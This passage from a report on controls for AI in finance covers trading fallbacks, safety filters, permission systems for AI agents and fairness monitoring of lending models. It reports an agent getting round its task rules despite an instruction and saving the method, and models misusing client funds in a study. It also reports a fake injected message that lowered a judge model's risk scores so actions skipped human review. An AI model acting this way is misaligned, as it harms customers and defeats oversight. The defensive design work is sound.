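Traders can work out the rule that a fallback follows and respond to it, whereas terrain doesn't respond to Auto GCAS. A fallback that sells at an even pace once losses reach a set level is easy to recognise. Other traders could sell ahead of it and buy the shares back more cheaply, making its exit more expensive.

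Announcing a large sale in advance, which economists call sunshine trading, may also help the seller. When someone sells a large amount in secret, buyers worry that the seller knows something bad about the company, and they offer less. If the seller has no inside knowledge and announces the sale first, buyers have less to fear and may offer more.

Barone and Lillo (2026) tested the two arguments in *Trading in the Sunshine or in the Shade* with data from Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange with public trading records. Traders there can use a built-in order that trades a slice every 30 seconds, and everyone can see its total size and duration from the start. Barone and Lillo compared 465,000 of these visible orders with 4.3 million hidden ones that they reconstructed from those records.

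At typical volatility, and after adjusting for differences in execution, visible orders moved the price about 0.09 percentage points less than hidden ones. They also had a smaller lasting effect. While a visible order was running, other traders offered more on the opposite side, and this response was stronger for larger orders. On average, then, visible orders attracted willing counterparties rather than predatory traders. Barone and Lillo cite similar findings from an experiment with briefly displayed orders on Nasdaq and from predictable trades by crude-oil funds.

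Applying this result to a fallback would be risky, because traders on Hyperliquid chose whether to show their orders, and those with a reason to hide them probably did. The median visible order was worth about $9,100, and 95% were below roughly $500,000. A forced sale of $40 million in a falling market would be much larger, and the theory predicts that showing orders is less attractive where predatory trading dominates. Even if the benefit carried over, it would be worth only $36,000, or 0.09% of the sale.

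A rival might also try to trigger the fallback deliberately. In the normal market, a price fall of only 0.9% would be enough, but by the square-root law, causing that fall would take about $82 million of sales, a fifth of the day's volume. Such manipulation is also illegal in most markets. Ordinary price moves are likely to trigger the fallback much more often than a rival would. A firm can make its fallback less predictable by varying the pace of its sales, but it must then verify each variation.

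### Choosing a fallback when no state is safe

Since the recoverable set depends on the fallback, a trading firm's choice of fallback also determines how early its monitor has to act.

Doing nothing is the simplest fallback, but it can increase risk. Suppose an AI has sold options that allow clients to buy 1 million shares at $50 each. It holds 500,000 shares as a hedge against a rise in the price. The hedge needs to grow as the price rises, so at $55 the AI may need 750,000 shares. If a kill switch has stopped it from trading, it has 250,000 shares too few, and each further $1 rise costs the firm about $250,000. Citigroup lost $2.7 million in 2018 in a similar way, when a purchase went through without its matching sale.

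The earlier formula for the $40 million position can include a delay before the sale. If the fallback waits *d* days and then sells over *T* days, the price risk is 3*σQ*√(*d* + *T*/3). The table uses the normal market and assumes that the firm eventually sells the whole position.

| Fallback | Exit cost plus price risk | What it needs to get right |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel open orders, then sell after a day | $3.02m | Which orders add risk and which reduce it |
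| Hold, then sell after a day | $3.02m | Whether the position is safe to keep |
| Hedge at once, then sell over a day | $1.24m, plus the cost of the hedge | How closely the hedge follows the share |
| Reduce the position to zero over a day | $1.64m | The size of the position and the pace of the sale |
| Hand over to a person, who starts the sale after an hour | $1.93m | Whether someone can understand the situation in time |

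Cancelling open orders is usually a good first step because it's fast and stops the position from growing. But it doesn't affect the shares the firm already owns, and it can remove a waiting sell order that would have reduced the risk. A switch that cancels orders selectively can leave such sell orders in place, but only if it can identify which orders are protective.

Holding makes sense when the AI is faulty but its positions offset each other, or when the market is so disorderly that a sale would fetch an absurdly low price. It's a poor choice for a large unhedged position. With a three-standard-deviation price move, the same $40 million could lose $2.4 million in a day, which is more than the budget.

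The hedge in the table is a sale of index futures, which gains value when the whole market falls. The fallback can usually sell these futures faster than the share because far more of them trade. The $1.24 million total assumes a correlation of 0.7 between the share and the index, at which the hedge removes only 29% of the price risk. At a correlation of 0.9, the total would be $0.86 million. In the stressed market, the total would be $2.42 million even at 0.9, which is still over the budget. The hedge also gives little protection against bad news specific to the company.

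Hedging and selling both depend on accurate records. If the position data is wrong, the fallback could hedge shares that the firm doesn't own, which is a new bet, or sell them, which creates a short position. Before trading, either fallback should confirm the position from a source that the AI can't alter, such as the broker's records.

A person can notice that the data are wrong or that the alarm is false, but the position stays at risk while they check. Waiting an hour raises the total from $1.64 million to $1.93 million, assuming a trading day of six and a half hours. The monitor would then have to alert someone before the position had lost more than about $70,000. It seems better to start reducing the position immediately and let the person stop the sale if the alarm is false.

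Zhang proposes, but does not test, a similar ladder for a system that hedges options. If the safety filter only adjusts a trade, staff record the adjustment and trading continues. If the filter can't satisfy all its limits, the firm freezes part of the trading and looks for the cause within a day. If the filter itself fails, a simpler hedging controller takes over while engineers investigate, so the positions don't go unhedged as they would with a plain kill switch.

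### Tests of safety filters in trading

Research on such filters in finance is at an early stage. *Stochastic Control Barrier Functions for Economics* (van Wijk, 2023) noted that finance had not yet made use of barrier functions, and tested them on a classic problem in which an investor divides money between a risky and a safe asset. The tests were simulations, and in the standard form of this problem the investor's trades don't affect the price.

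Zhang's filter constrains a reinforcement-learning system that hedges options. It limits how much the system can borrow and how fast it can change its positions, and it sets a band around the ideal hedge within which no trade is needed. It also blocks trades that go against the system's own signals. When it changes a trade, it records which limit caused the change.

In simulated markets that included market impact, the filter prevented any breach of the hard limits whenever some trade satisfied all of them. This follows from how the filter works, so it isn't much evidence of safety. How often no such trade exists matters more. Zhang describes these cases as rare in the simulations, and when they occur the filter can only penalise and record the breach. The simulations included neither real price data nor traders who try to exploit the system, and Zhang cautions that safety guarantees are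 not security guarantees.

*Learning Stock Trading Policies via Barycenter-Based Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Orra, Choudhary and Thakur, 2026) tests a trading system on real prices. The system learns from five existing trading strategies and then improves by trial and error. A barrier function limits its drawdown, the fall in the portfolio's value from its highest point. The safety margin *B* is the maximum allowed drawdown minus the current one, and a trade may use up at most a tenth of this margin per day. The system predicts the next day's portfolio value by assuming that every share's return will be one standard deviation below its recent average.

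Suppose the maximum drawdown is 20% and a portfolio has fallen from $1 million to $900,000, all of it in shares with a volatility of 2% and no recent trend. The drawdown is 10%, so *B* is also 10 percentage points, and the predicted drawdown for the next day may not exceed 11%. This allows a predicted loss of $10,000. Since the filter assumes a 2% fall, the system may hold only $500,000 of shares and must sell the other $400,000 (ignoring fees).

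One standard deviation is a mild assumption. If a single share's returns are normally distributed, it does worse than that on about one day in six, although thirty shares seldom all do so together. If a sudden fall takes the drawdown past its maximum, *B* becomes negative, and the condition requires *B* to recover by a tenth the next day. Even a portfolio held entirely in cash cannot do that, so the filter may not permit any trade in a falling market.

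The researchers tested the system on thirty large shares in each of four markets, from January 2024 to September 2025. On the American shares, the largest drawdown was 18.0% with the filter and 25.9% without it, while the total return was nearly the same (54.0% and 53.0%). This is good evidence that the filter reduced this system's risk, but it doesn't show that the filtered system was safe, because buying and holding the same shares had a maximum drawdown of 15.9%. In Taiwan, the filtered system's drawdown reached 28.4%. The loosest limit tried in the comparison on American shares was 20%, so if the limit for Taiwan was no looser, the filter didn't enforce it.

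The simulated trades were made at the day's closing price with a 0.1% fee, and they had no effect on the price. This is a reasonable simplification for a portfolio that starts with 1 million in cash and spreads it over thirty large companies, but the test can't show whether the filter would work for a fund whose own sales move the market.

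## How can an AI agent be given limited authority over money?

The trading systems in those tests could only choose how much of each stock to hold, so a few numerical limits covered everything they did. An AI agent that works in language can also quote a fee, promise a refund, recommend an investment or rewrite a risk rule. Some of these actions move no money at first, so a cap on payments or positions does not stop them.

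Suppose a customer asks an exchange's agent for the fee on a $20,000 trade. The agent finds a rate of 0.10% in the fee schedule and prepares to answer $20. Before it replies, a promotion ends and the rate rises to 0.25%, which makes the fee $50. If the agent still quotes $20, it promises a price the firm no longer offers, without breaking any numerical limit.

*Context Is Not Authority* (Tang, Liu et al., 2026) argues that AI agents act without authority when they treat information as permission. An agent might take a remark that a share has momentum as an instruction to buy it. It might take a record that the firm has set aside collateral for an order as permission to send the order, although nobody has checked the current price. Or a manager might ask it to relax the loss limits for institutional accounts after hours, and the agent might turn this into a rule even though the manager never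 said how far to relax the limits or how to undo the change. Checking facts doesn't prevent these failures, because the information may be correct.

### Why instructions are not enough

A firm can't rely on instructions alone to limit what an agent does, because language models don't always obey them. *Chat Bankman-Fried*, a 2024 study by researchers at the Bank of Italy, put models in the role of the chief executive of a financial firm who could misuse customers' money to repay the firm's debts. The models differed widely in how likely they were to do so, and their choices changed with expected profits and regulation. Those models are now several generations old, so the study is mainly of historical interest.

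Claude Sonnet 5.5 traded with itself in Nandi and colleagues' simulated exchange, which is newer evidence of rule-breaking, though not under pressure. Self-trading can mislead others about demand, and many markets restrict it, but a market maker with orders on both sides can also do it by accident. The result therefore shows that the firm needs a control, but does not show that the model intended to deceive anyone.

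*Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) describes a clearer case from outside finance, in which an agent found a way around the rules of its task environment and used it despite an explicit instruction not to. The agent then saved the method for later use.

Having a second model judge the first one's actions is only a partial safeguard. Zabolotnii describes a system in which a model rated the danger of each action out of 10, and any action rated 3 or more had to wait for a person. When testers inserted a fake user message into the text the judging model read, its average rating of one harmful action fell from 8.1 to 3.7. In 12 of 30 runs the rating fell below 3, so the action could go ahead without review.

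### Permission for one exact action

SAGE-Fin, the design that Tang and colleagues published in August 2026, lets the agent propose anything but leaves the decision to separate software that follows fixed rules. An action passes through these steps:

1. A compiler turns the agent's text into a typed proposal. This records the kind of action, the customer or account, the amount of authority requested, the evidence required and the claims that the text must not make. If the compiler can't interpret the text, it rejects the proposal.
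2. The software looks for each piece of required evidence and records anything missing, stale or unapproved as "coverage debt".
3. A controller works out how much authority the evidence and current conditions allow.
4. If the proposal fits, the software issues a receipt. The receipt covers one type of action, one customer and one exact text or order, and it has an expiry time and conditions that must still hold when the agent uses it.
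5. When the agent tries to act, a gate rebuilds the proposal from current data and checks it against the receipt.
6. After a trade, the software compares the result with what the receipt allowed. If the price was worse than permitted, the agent has less authority until someone clears the incident.

Coverage debt can restrict an action without blocking it. In the prototype, a trading agent's authority has five levels: blocked, diagnosis, education, simulated trading and small live trades. If a proposed live trade has a fresh price but no estimate of slippage (the gap between the expected price and the actual one), the agent may only simulate it. Each condition sets a maximum level, and the controller applies the lowest of these, so a strong trading signal can't make up for a missing risk check.

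Here is how the $20 fee quote would go through these steps, if the firm treats a fee schedule as fresh for ten minutes:

| Time | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The agent proposes "Your fee will be $20", using the current schedule but last month's record of the customer's account tier | The old record becomes debt, so the agent may only explain fees in general terms |
| 10:01 | The agent fetches today's record of the tier | The debt disappears |
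| 10:02 | The software issues a receipt for this sentence, valid until 10:08 if the schedule stays the same | The agent may send the sentence |
| 10:04 | The promotion ends and the firm publishes a new schedule | The receipt's condition no longer holds |
| 10:05 | The customer finishes a security check, and the agent tries to send the sentence | The gate rejects it |
| 10:06 | The agent proposes "Your fee will be $50" | The software issues a new receipt and the gate lets the sentence through |

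A check at 10:02 alone would not have stopped the wrong price from being sent at 10:05. An expiry time would not have stopped it either, because the receipt was valid until 10:08.

The receipt also prevents some other mistakes. It contains a hash, a short code that the software calculates from the exact text. If the agent changed the sentence to "Your fee will be $20 all month", the hash would no longer match. The agent also could not use the receipt to place the customer's trade, because the gate for trades accepts only receipts for trades.

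A manager's spoken instruction goes through more steps before it takes effect. The software first converts it into a fixed rule that states the accounts it covers, the threshold, the fallback and the way to undo it. The firm then tests the rule on prepared cases and runs it in shadow mode, which records what the rule would have done without enforcing it. Even if the rule passes, it takes effect only after its owner approves that exact version.

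Tang and colleagues prove that no action can take effect without a valid receipt, assuming complete mediation and a trustworthy compiler, clock and data feeds. The compiler is probably the hardest of these to trust, because it has to interpret language. If it classifies a personal recommendation as general education, every later check applies the wrong requirements.

The prototype also doesn't record which receipts the agent has used, so it can't reliably stop the agent from reusing a receipt for the same action while the conditions still hold. Repeating a fee quote is harmless, but repeating a payment would send the money twice.

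### Tests of SAGE-Fin

The researchers wrote 616 test cases and ran five sets of rules on each, which gave 3,080 outputs. The rule sets ranged from a simple filter on wording to the full design. Most of the cases (576) came from combining different values for the age of the data, market conditions, losses, position size and wording.

All 3,080 outputs matched the answers the researchers had written for them. A separate prototype made the same decision as the full design in all 616 cases. But the researchers wrote the rules and the answers together, and they fitted the prototype to the same cases. They say the results establish conformance, meaning the software does what its design specifies, but not independent safety accuracy. The test cases were structured data, so they don't show whether the compiler would interpret a real model's text correctly.

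The comparison between rule sets still helps show what each part does. The full design rejected 587 of the cases. The three simplest rule sets approved about half of these, and a version that checks receipts only when it issues them approved 61. The full design rejected all eight cases in which a receipt was valid at first but conditions then changed. The prototype also passed 22 automated tests, which cover only selected parts of it.

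Tang and colleagues also describe three real failures of an older customer-service system:

- It repeated an answer about resetting identity verification, although the customer had already received it and the problem remained unsolved.
- It quoted a fee from a general schedule to a customer whose account had different fees.
- It moved a case to the next stage without the information needed to route it to a person.

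The older system stopped none of the three cases, as a second analyst confirmed. SAGE-Fin never handled them, so the researchers could only work out afterwards what it should have done. Because the researchers were allowed to disclose only these three cases, nobody can calculate a failure rate.

SAGE-Fin's reply checker later ran on an unnamed digital-asset platform with real customers. An operations team separate from the developers reviewed it and said it was very useful. However, the published account doesn't include how many bad replies it stopped or how many good ones it blocked. The parts for trades and risk rules are still prototypes.

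### Mandatory checks or a risk score

SAGE-Fin refuses an action if any required condition fails. Many risk systems instead add up warning signs and refuse only if the total is high enough. Zabolotnii argues against using such scores to decide whether to allow an action, because good results on some checks can then outweigh a failure on another.

Suppose a payment system adds 0.45 to a payment's score for an unapproved payee, 0.30 for an amount over the limit and 0.25 for an out-of-date invoice, and refuses payments that score 0.6 or more. A payment to an unapproved payee with nothing else wrong scores 0.45 and goes through. So does a payment that is over the limit and based on an out-of-date invoice, which scores 0.55. The weights and the threshold come from a software vendor's published example for screening messages. In that example, a message that was 85% likely to be asking for someone's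 login details scored only 0.38.

Zabolotnii's alternative is the runtime assurance contract, which sets mandatory gates for an agent's actions. The gates check, for example, whether the action is within bounds, the information is fresh and the component is suitable for the task. Each gate returns pass, fail or unknown, and the agent may act only if all return pass. If a required reviewer is unavailable, the action waits or stops. An approval applies only to the version the reviewer saw, so it lapses if the data or the rules change before the agent acts.

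A score can produce the same decisions as mandatory gates only if its threshold is low enough. Zabolotnii proves that when each warning sign is either present or absent, the two methods always agree if the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight, which is 0.25 in the payment example. Any single warning sign is then enough to refuse the payment, as it is with mandatory gates.

Zabolotnii tested both methods on file changes proposed by coding agents, not on financial decisions. With the vendor's settings, the score admitted 56 of 63 changes it should have blocked, while the gates admitted none. A score with the best possible settings also admitted none, but Zabolotnii found those settings only by looking at the results.

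The gates did much worse on cases that their designer had not written. A model from another company wrote 124 new cases without seeing the gates' code, and the gates admitted 35 of the 79 harmful changes in them. Some of these were outside the gates' intended scope or resulted from flaws in the test. Excluding those cases, the gates still missed 16 of 62, about a quarter. The best score missed exactly the same cases because it relied on the same detectors as the gates.

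This limitation would matter a great deal for payments. If a fraudster changes an approved supplier's bank details, a gate that checks only the supplier's name lets the payment through. Making that gate mandatory wouldn't stop this fraud, so the firm also needs a gate that checks the bank details.

Another test used 24 invented scenarios in which an agent tried to merge changes into shared code. Two AI judges rated the contract's decisions correct on all 72 attempts, but a conventional system with the same checks and memory did equally well. The benefit therefore seems to come from the checks, however a firm implements them.

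### Charging each action to a reserve

Mandatory gates treat a $10 mistake and a $10,000 mistake alike unless someone writes separate rules for them. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) proposes giving the agent a risk budget and deducting each action's risk from it, much as an insurer sets money aside for each policy. The agent can act on its own until the budget runs out.

Every action belongs to one of seven classes. Four cover reading, adding, changing and deleting data, two cover small and large payments, and one covers commitments to outsiders, such as sending an email. The riskier classes have a fixed fallback. A large payment falls back to a draft for a person to approve, and a deletion falls back to a note of what the agent would have deleted.

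When the agent proposes a large payment, the software estimates how much more the firm could lose by making the payment than by using the fallback. This estimate plus a safety margin is the payment's reserve. If the remaining budget covers the reserve, the software deducts it and issues a token for that exact payment. The deduction happens in a single step, so two agents can't spend the same part of the budget. The token becomes invalid if the relevant data change before the agent uses it.

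For example, suppose an agent has a risk budget of $1,000 and issues refunds of $600 each. The estimated loss per refund is $80 and the safety margin is $40, so the software reserves $120 of the budget for each refund. The agent can issue eight refunds, which use $960, and the ninth becomes a draft for a person to review. The limit applies even if all eight refunds were correct, because the software deducts the $120 reserve rather than the actual loss.

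The reserves must be large to give a strong guarantee. Suppose the firm wants a 95% chance that total losses never exceed total reserves over 100 actions. The simplest method divides the permitted 5% equally among the actions, so each reserve may be too small in only 0.05% of cases, or 1 in 2,000. The firm would need thousands of comparable past refunds to estimate such a rare loss directly. It would also have to assume that fraudsters don't change their methods. Chen does not use new data to test whether the reserves are large enough, but leaves that for later work.

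Small payments are another weak point, because Chen's design approves them in advance and doesn't count them against the agent's risk budget. If "small" means up to $500, an agent could issue ten refunds of $450 without using any of that budget. The design is meant to detect when an agent has split one payment into several and treat the parts as one, so the protection depends on how well this works. A separate daily cap on small payments would be a sensible addition.

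Chen applied the method to a database, a simulated refund service, and recordings of agents doing retail and airline tasks. The budget needed to release half of the agents' consequential actions ranged from 289 to 6,457 units, a 22-fold difference, so a firm can't assume that a budget that works for one business will work for another. In a live test with three models and a database, a low budget prevented all losses. The models differed in how many more actions they proposed after a refusal, which suggests that a firm should retest its budget when it changes models.

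### General rule languages

A firm can also write its own checks in a general rule language such as AgentSpec, by Wang, Poskitt and Sun, in which each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, a payment firm could write a rule that runs before each transfer and stops it if the payee is not on the approved list.

AgentSpec could express many of SAGE-Fin's individual checks, and Tang and colleagues don't claim that SAGE-Fin is more expressive. But SAGE-Fin comes with a structure for financial proposals, evidence and receipts, while a firm that uses AgentSpec has to design this structure as well as the rules.

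The designs would treat the same mistake differently. Suppose an agent proposes a $900 refund based on a two-day-old account record, but the firm requires a same-day record.

| Design | Outcome |
|---|---|
| SAGE-Fin | The old record becomes coverage debt, and the agent gets no receipt for the refund |
| Runtime assurance contract | The gate for fresh information fails, and the agent has to update the record and try again |
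| Action pricing | The refund goes ahead if the budget covers its reserve, unless the firm has also made a fresh record a precondition |
| AgentSpec | The refund stops only if someone has written a rule about old records |

Action pricing is the most likely of these to let the refund through, because it depends mainly on how much the firm can afford to lose. It would work better alongside mandatory checks than in place of them.

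Research on trading agents has paid less attention to such controls. In their 2026 survey, Xia and colleagues found that papers often mention position limits, loss triggers and kill switches but rarely describe them in enough detail to reproduce, though the survey gives no count. It reports that only 47 of the 80 systems specified how their decisions became executed trades. Without that information, readers can't tell where a control would have to sit. Some newer studies are more specific, for example defining adjustable rules for when an agent must close a losing position.

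### Signed payment mandates

All of these designs assume that one firm controls both the agent and the gate. When a customer's agent buys something from a shop, the shop and the bank also need evidence that the customer gave the agent permission. A payment mandate is a digitally signed record that provides this evidence. Only someone with the customer's secret key can create the signature, and any later change to the record makes the signature invalid.

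The original version of the Agent Payments Protocol, which Google announced in September 2025, has three types of mandate. If the customer is present, she signs a cart mandate for the exact goods and price. If she wants the agent to buy something later, she signs an intent mandate with conditions such as a maximum price and an expiry date. A payment mandate shows the bank and the card network that an agent was involved and whether the customer was present. The cart mandate is the closest to a SAGE-Fin receipt, because it covers one exact purchase.

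To enforce a spending cap, one party, such as the bank, has to keep a running total and reserve each amount before it approves the payment, as Chen's software does. A signature alone isn't enough. Suppose a customer signs a mandate for running shoes costing up to $300 in total. The agent shows the mandate to two shops at the same moment and buys a $250 pair from each. Both shops see a valid signature and a price within the cap, but the agent has spent $500.

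When a customer revokes an agent's mandate, the signature on it remains mathematically valid. She therefore has to tell whoever approves the payments, and that party has to check for cancelled mandates before each payment. If it updates its list of cancellations only every ten minutes, the agent can keep spending for up to ten minutes. A short expiry time limits the damage if her message doesn't arrive, but neither measure recovers money the agent has already sent.

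The mandate proves that the customer agreed to its conditions, but not that she would have agreed to a particular purchase that meets them. If the agent buys a $290 pair in the wrong size from a shop that accepts no returns, the purchase satisfies every condition she signed. The same is true if hidden text on the shop's website persuades the agent to choose the most expensive pair.

This affects who pays for the mistake, because payment laws commonly give customers stronger refund rights for payments they did not authorise. A bank could argue that the signed mandate authorised the purchase, while the customer could argue that the agent or the shop was at fault. The agent's developer might also be partly responsible, depending on its contract with the customer. A signature helps to establish what each party agreed to, but not how they should divide the loss.

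More specific conditions would leave less room for dispute. The customer could name the model, the size and the return policy in the mandate, but she would then have to do much of the shopping herself.

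## How can lending and other decisions about customers be monitored when harm appears late?

Checking decisions one at a time, as with payments, can miss a faulty lending model because the harm is in the pattern of decisions. For example, if a lender refuses thousands of people with short credit histories who would have repaid, rereading one applicant's file won't reveal the fault.

Other decisions about customers have the same problem. An insurer may be able to defend each premium while overcharging a whole neighbourhood. Blocking one genuine payment is an acceptable error for a fraud filter, but the filter may repeatedly block genuine payments from the same group of people. An adviser's recommendations may each look suitable, yet together put too many retired clients into risky funds. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) notes that a few decisions can't show whether a system treats groups fairly.

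The true outcome also arrives late. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) calls the wait between a decision and its outcome the blind period. For card fraud it lasts days or weeks, until customers report payments they didn't make. For loans it can last a year or more, and for insurance claims several years. The blind period never ends for a refused loan, and it may never end for a blocked payment, because there may be no evidence of whether the payment was fraudulent.

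### What a lender can watch in the meantime

Changes in applicants' data are visible immediately, and the distance scores described earlier can detect them. Other signals appear over the next few months.

| Signal | When it appears | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rates by group | The same day | A model that has become worse for everyone equally |
| Overrides, where staff reverse the model's decision | Days | Errors that staff share with the model |
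| Complaints | Weeks | People who don't know that they could complain |
| Early arrears | One to three months | Everyone the lender refused |

Early arrears are the closest substitute for defaults. Suppose a lender grants 1,200 loans a month, and 2% of borrowers normally miss a payment in their first three months. If 3% of one month's borrowers miss a payment in that period, the increase is about 2.5 times the usual random variation, which is fairly strong evidence that it isn't due to chance. The lender has this evidence nine months before the first informative defaults.

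Monitoring only the inputs can miss serious changes in how they relate to outcomes. Solozobov altered a set of about 590,000 card transactions and tested whether a combination of signals could detect the changes without data on which payments were fraudulent. It detected every change that affected the inputs, but none that altered only their link to fraud. In lending, this kind of change could happen when a large employer is about to close, because its workers would apply with the same jobs and salaries as before but be much more likely to default.

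Some firms estimate a model's accuracy from its own confidence scores. Solozobov points out that this usually overestimates accuracy when the relationship between customer data and outcomes changes, because the confidence scores are then wrong too.

### Adding up small changes

A gradual change may never produce one alarming week. A cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses until they become hard to explain by chance:

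> *S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *μ* − *k*), with an alarm when *S*ₜ > *h*

Here *x*ₜ is the latest reading, *μ* is its normal value, *k* is an allowance for small departures, and *h* is the alarm threshold. According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024), users often set *k* to half a standard deviation and *h* to four standard deviations. A smaller *h* gives earlier alarms but more false ones.

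Suppose a lender normally approves 60% of applicants from group A and 54% from group B, a gap of 6 percentage points. It decides 250 applications from each group per week, so random variation gives the weekly gap a standard deviation of about 4.4 points. *k* is then 2.2 points and *h* is 17.7 points. From week 3, the model approves 48% of group B on average, so the underlying gap widens to 12 points.

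| Week | Gap (points) | Change in the sum (gap − 8.2) | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −3.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | +0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 13 | +4.8 | 5.6 |
| 4 | 9 | +0.8 | 6.4 |
| 5 | 13 | +4.8 | 11.2 |
| 6 | 12 | +3.8 | 15.0 |
| 7 | 13 | +4.8 | 19.8: alarm |

No single week would have failed a test at the 5% level, because a one-week test requires a gap above 13.3 points. With these settings, CUSUM takes between five and six weeks on average to detect this change, and it raises a false alarm about once every six years.

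This chart detects a change from normal, but the normal gap may itself be too large. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) instead measures how far the gap exceeds a fixed limit of 10 points plus a slack of 1 point. The paper tests this only on simulated changes.

*Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) distinguishes a change in how many borrowers do something from a change in which borrowers do it. When mortgage rates fall, many more people repay early to refinance, but a model may still rank them correctly by how likely they are to do so. If it does, the lender needs to adjust the predicted total but doesn't need to rebuild the model.

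Xu simulated a loan model whose scores gradually lost 45% of their connection with outcomes. A CUSUM on the scores detected every case, with a median delay of 16 months, but it also raised an alarm in 81% of simulations in which only the total had risen sharply. Xu's own test ignored changes in the total and detected 99% of the cases in which the scores had weakened, but its median delay was 45 months. Two common industry charts, at their usual thresholds, raised an alarm in nearly every simulation in which the model was still acceptable.

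### How many decisions does a test need?

The lender may prefer one test with a definite answer: is the gap still 6 points, or has it grown to 12? A formula adapted from Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, gives the number of decisions needed in each group:

> *n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*_A(1 − *p*_A) + *p*_B(1 − *p*_B)] / (change in the gap)²

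For a one-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm, *z*₁ is 1.645. For a 90% chance of detecting the change (the test's power), *z*₂ is 1.282. The result is:

> *n* = 2.927² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.48 × 0.52) / 0.06² ≈ 1,165

At 50 decisions a day in each group, this takes about 23 working days. By then the lender has refused about 70 more people from group B than it would have at the old rate. A change half as large would take about four times as many decisions, or more than four months.

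A lender knows its approval rates immediately. But to compare the share of creditworthy applicants it approves in each group, it must know who was creditworthy. In an income-prediction example, Singh and colleagues found that this kind of comparison also needed about 1.6 times as many cases.

The calculation assumes the lender knows each applicant's group. American lenders are generally not allowed to ask about race on non-mortgage applications, so they often estimate it from names and addresses. Suppose the estimate is wrong for a fifth of each group, and the groups are the same size. The gap then appears to grow from 3.6 to 7.2 points instead of from 6 to 12, and the test needs about 3,270 decisions per group, or 65 days.

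### How repeated testing changes the answer

The 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single test. If the lender runs a new test on fresh data every 23 days, it runs ten tests a year, and the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. To keep the yearly chance at 5%, it could run six tests, each with a false-alarm rate of 0.83%. Each test would then need about 1,840 decisions per group, which would take 37 days to collect.

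The same problem affects monthly reports. In Xu's simulations, ordinary 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in all 36 monthly reports only 14% to 18% of the time. *Monitoring Machine Learning Models* (2023) also found that repeating a test without correcting for the repetition raised many false alarms, while CUSUM-based methods kept the false alarm rate near the intended 5% when a model's accuracy did not change.

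Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, offer a test that a lender can check after every decision. An imaginary sceptic starts with $1 and bets that the gap exceeds the tolerance. For the lender's tolerance of 6 points, each pair of applicants, one from each group, could change her money as follows:

> new wealth = old wealth × [1 + 0.12 × (*A* − *B* − 0.06)]

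*A* and *B* are 1 if the lender approves the applicant from that group and 0 if it refuses. If the true gap is 6 points or less, her wealth doesn't grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the lender checks.

If the true gap is 12 points, she reaches $20 after about 820 pairs on average, or 16 days, and she gets there within 33 days nine times in ten. The lender usually gets its answer sooner than with the 23-day test, but sometimes later. A bet size of 0.12 suits a gap of 12 points, but the lender wouldn't know the gap in advance, so Chugg and colleagues adjust the bet as decisions come in.

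*Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) describes monitors that update an estimate of the fairness gap and its margin of error after each decision, instead of raising an alarm.

None of these tests can explain why a gap has grown. An advertising campaign that attracts more low-income applicants from group B would also widen it, even if the model treated every applicant as before. The alarm is a reason to investigate, and the lender has to decide what to do in the meantime.

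### What can a lender fall back on?

Switching the model off harms people if it leaves them waiting for money they need. The lender has several other options, each of which protects different people.

Manual review suits small numbers of decisions. In the example, the lender now refuses about 46 of its 100 daily applicants. At 20 minutes each, reviewing every refusal takes about 15 hours a day, which is the work of two full-time employees. The reviewers need to be able to disagree with the model, and staff who haven't judged an application themselves for years may have lost that ability.

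An older scorecard, a simple table that awards points for things like income and past repayments, can decide applications as quickly as the model. It is the closest equivalent to an aircraft's fallback controller. Knight Capital's failed repair showed that returning to a familiar earlier version can be unsafe. The old scorecard may have a wider gap than the new model, which the lender can check by first running it in shadow mode on current applications.

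When a lender pauses refusals, the model can still approve applicants, but anyone it would refuse waits for a decision from a person or a corrected model. This prevents new wrongful refusals without lending to everybody. The pause can't last long, because someone buying a house may lose it while waiting, and it does nothing about loans that the model wrongly approves.

The lender can also correct decisions later, if it has kept each application and the version of the model used to decide it. In the 23 days before the test is complete, the lender refuses about 606 people from group B. Only about 70 of these refusals result from the change, but the lender can't tell which ones, so it has to reconsider all 606. Some of these people will have already borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate, and a late offer won't refund the extra interest they paid.

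### Refusing wrongly and lending wrongly

Approving more people whenever the monitor raises an alarm can harm both the lender and any borrowers who can't repay. *Algorithmic decision making methods for fair credit scoring* (2022) warns that fairness rules can backfire in this way, because a default damages the borrower's credit record and makes the next loan harder to get.

The highest default risk worth accepting depends on whose losses are counted. In an invented example, a lender earns $1,000 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $6,000 on a default. Lending breaks even at a default probability of 1,000/7,000, or 14%. If a wrongful refusal costs a good applicant another $1,000, because she has to borrow at a higher rate, the break-even point rises to 2,000/8,000, or 25%. If a default also costs the borrower $4,000, it falls to 2,000/12,000, or 17%. The losses to applicants and borrowers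 are hard to measure in practice.

A lender that learns only from defaults will tend to become too cautious, because it never finds out which of the applicants it refused would have repaid. It can reduce this bias by approving a small random share of the applicants just below its approval threshold and observing how they repay. Some of them will default, so it makes sense to keep these loans small.

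If refusals rise without explanation, pausing automatic refusals and reviewing them seems the best first step. If early arrears rise without explanation, a stricter scorecard or a lower maximum loan is probably better.

### Agents that pass local checks and discriminate together

Lenders may soon divide a loan decision among several AI agents, each with its own checks. De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), researchers at Santander's AI laboratory, argue in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* that every agent can pass its checks while the lender as a whole discriminates.

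Their central example involves two groups who are equally creditworthy, but one has thin files, meaning short or sparse credit records. Each agent subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from its estimate:

> score = estimated creditworthiness − *λ* × uncertainty

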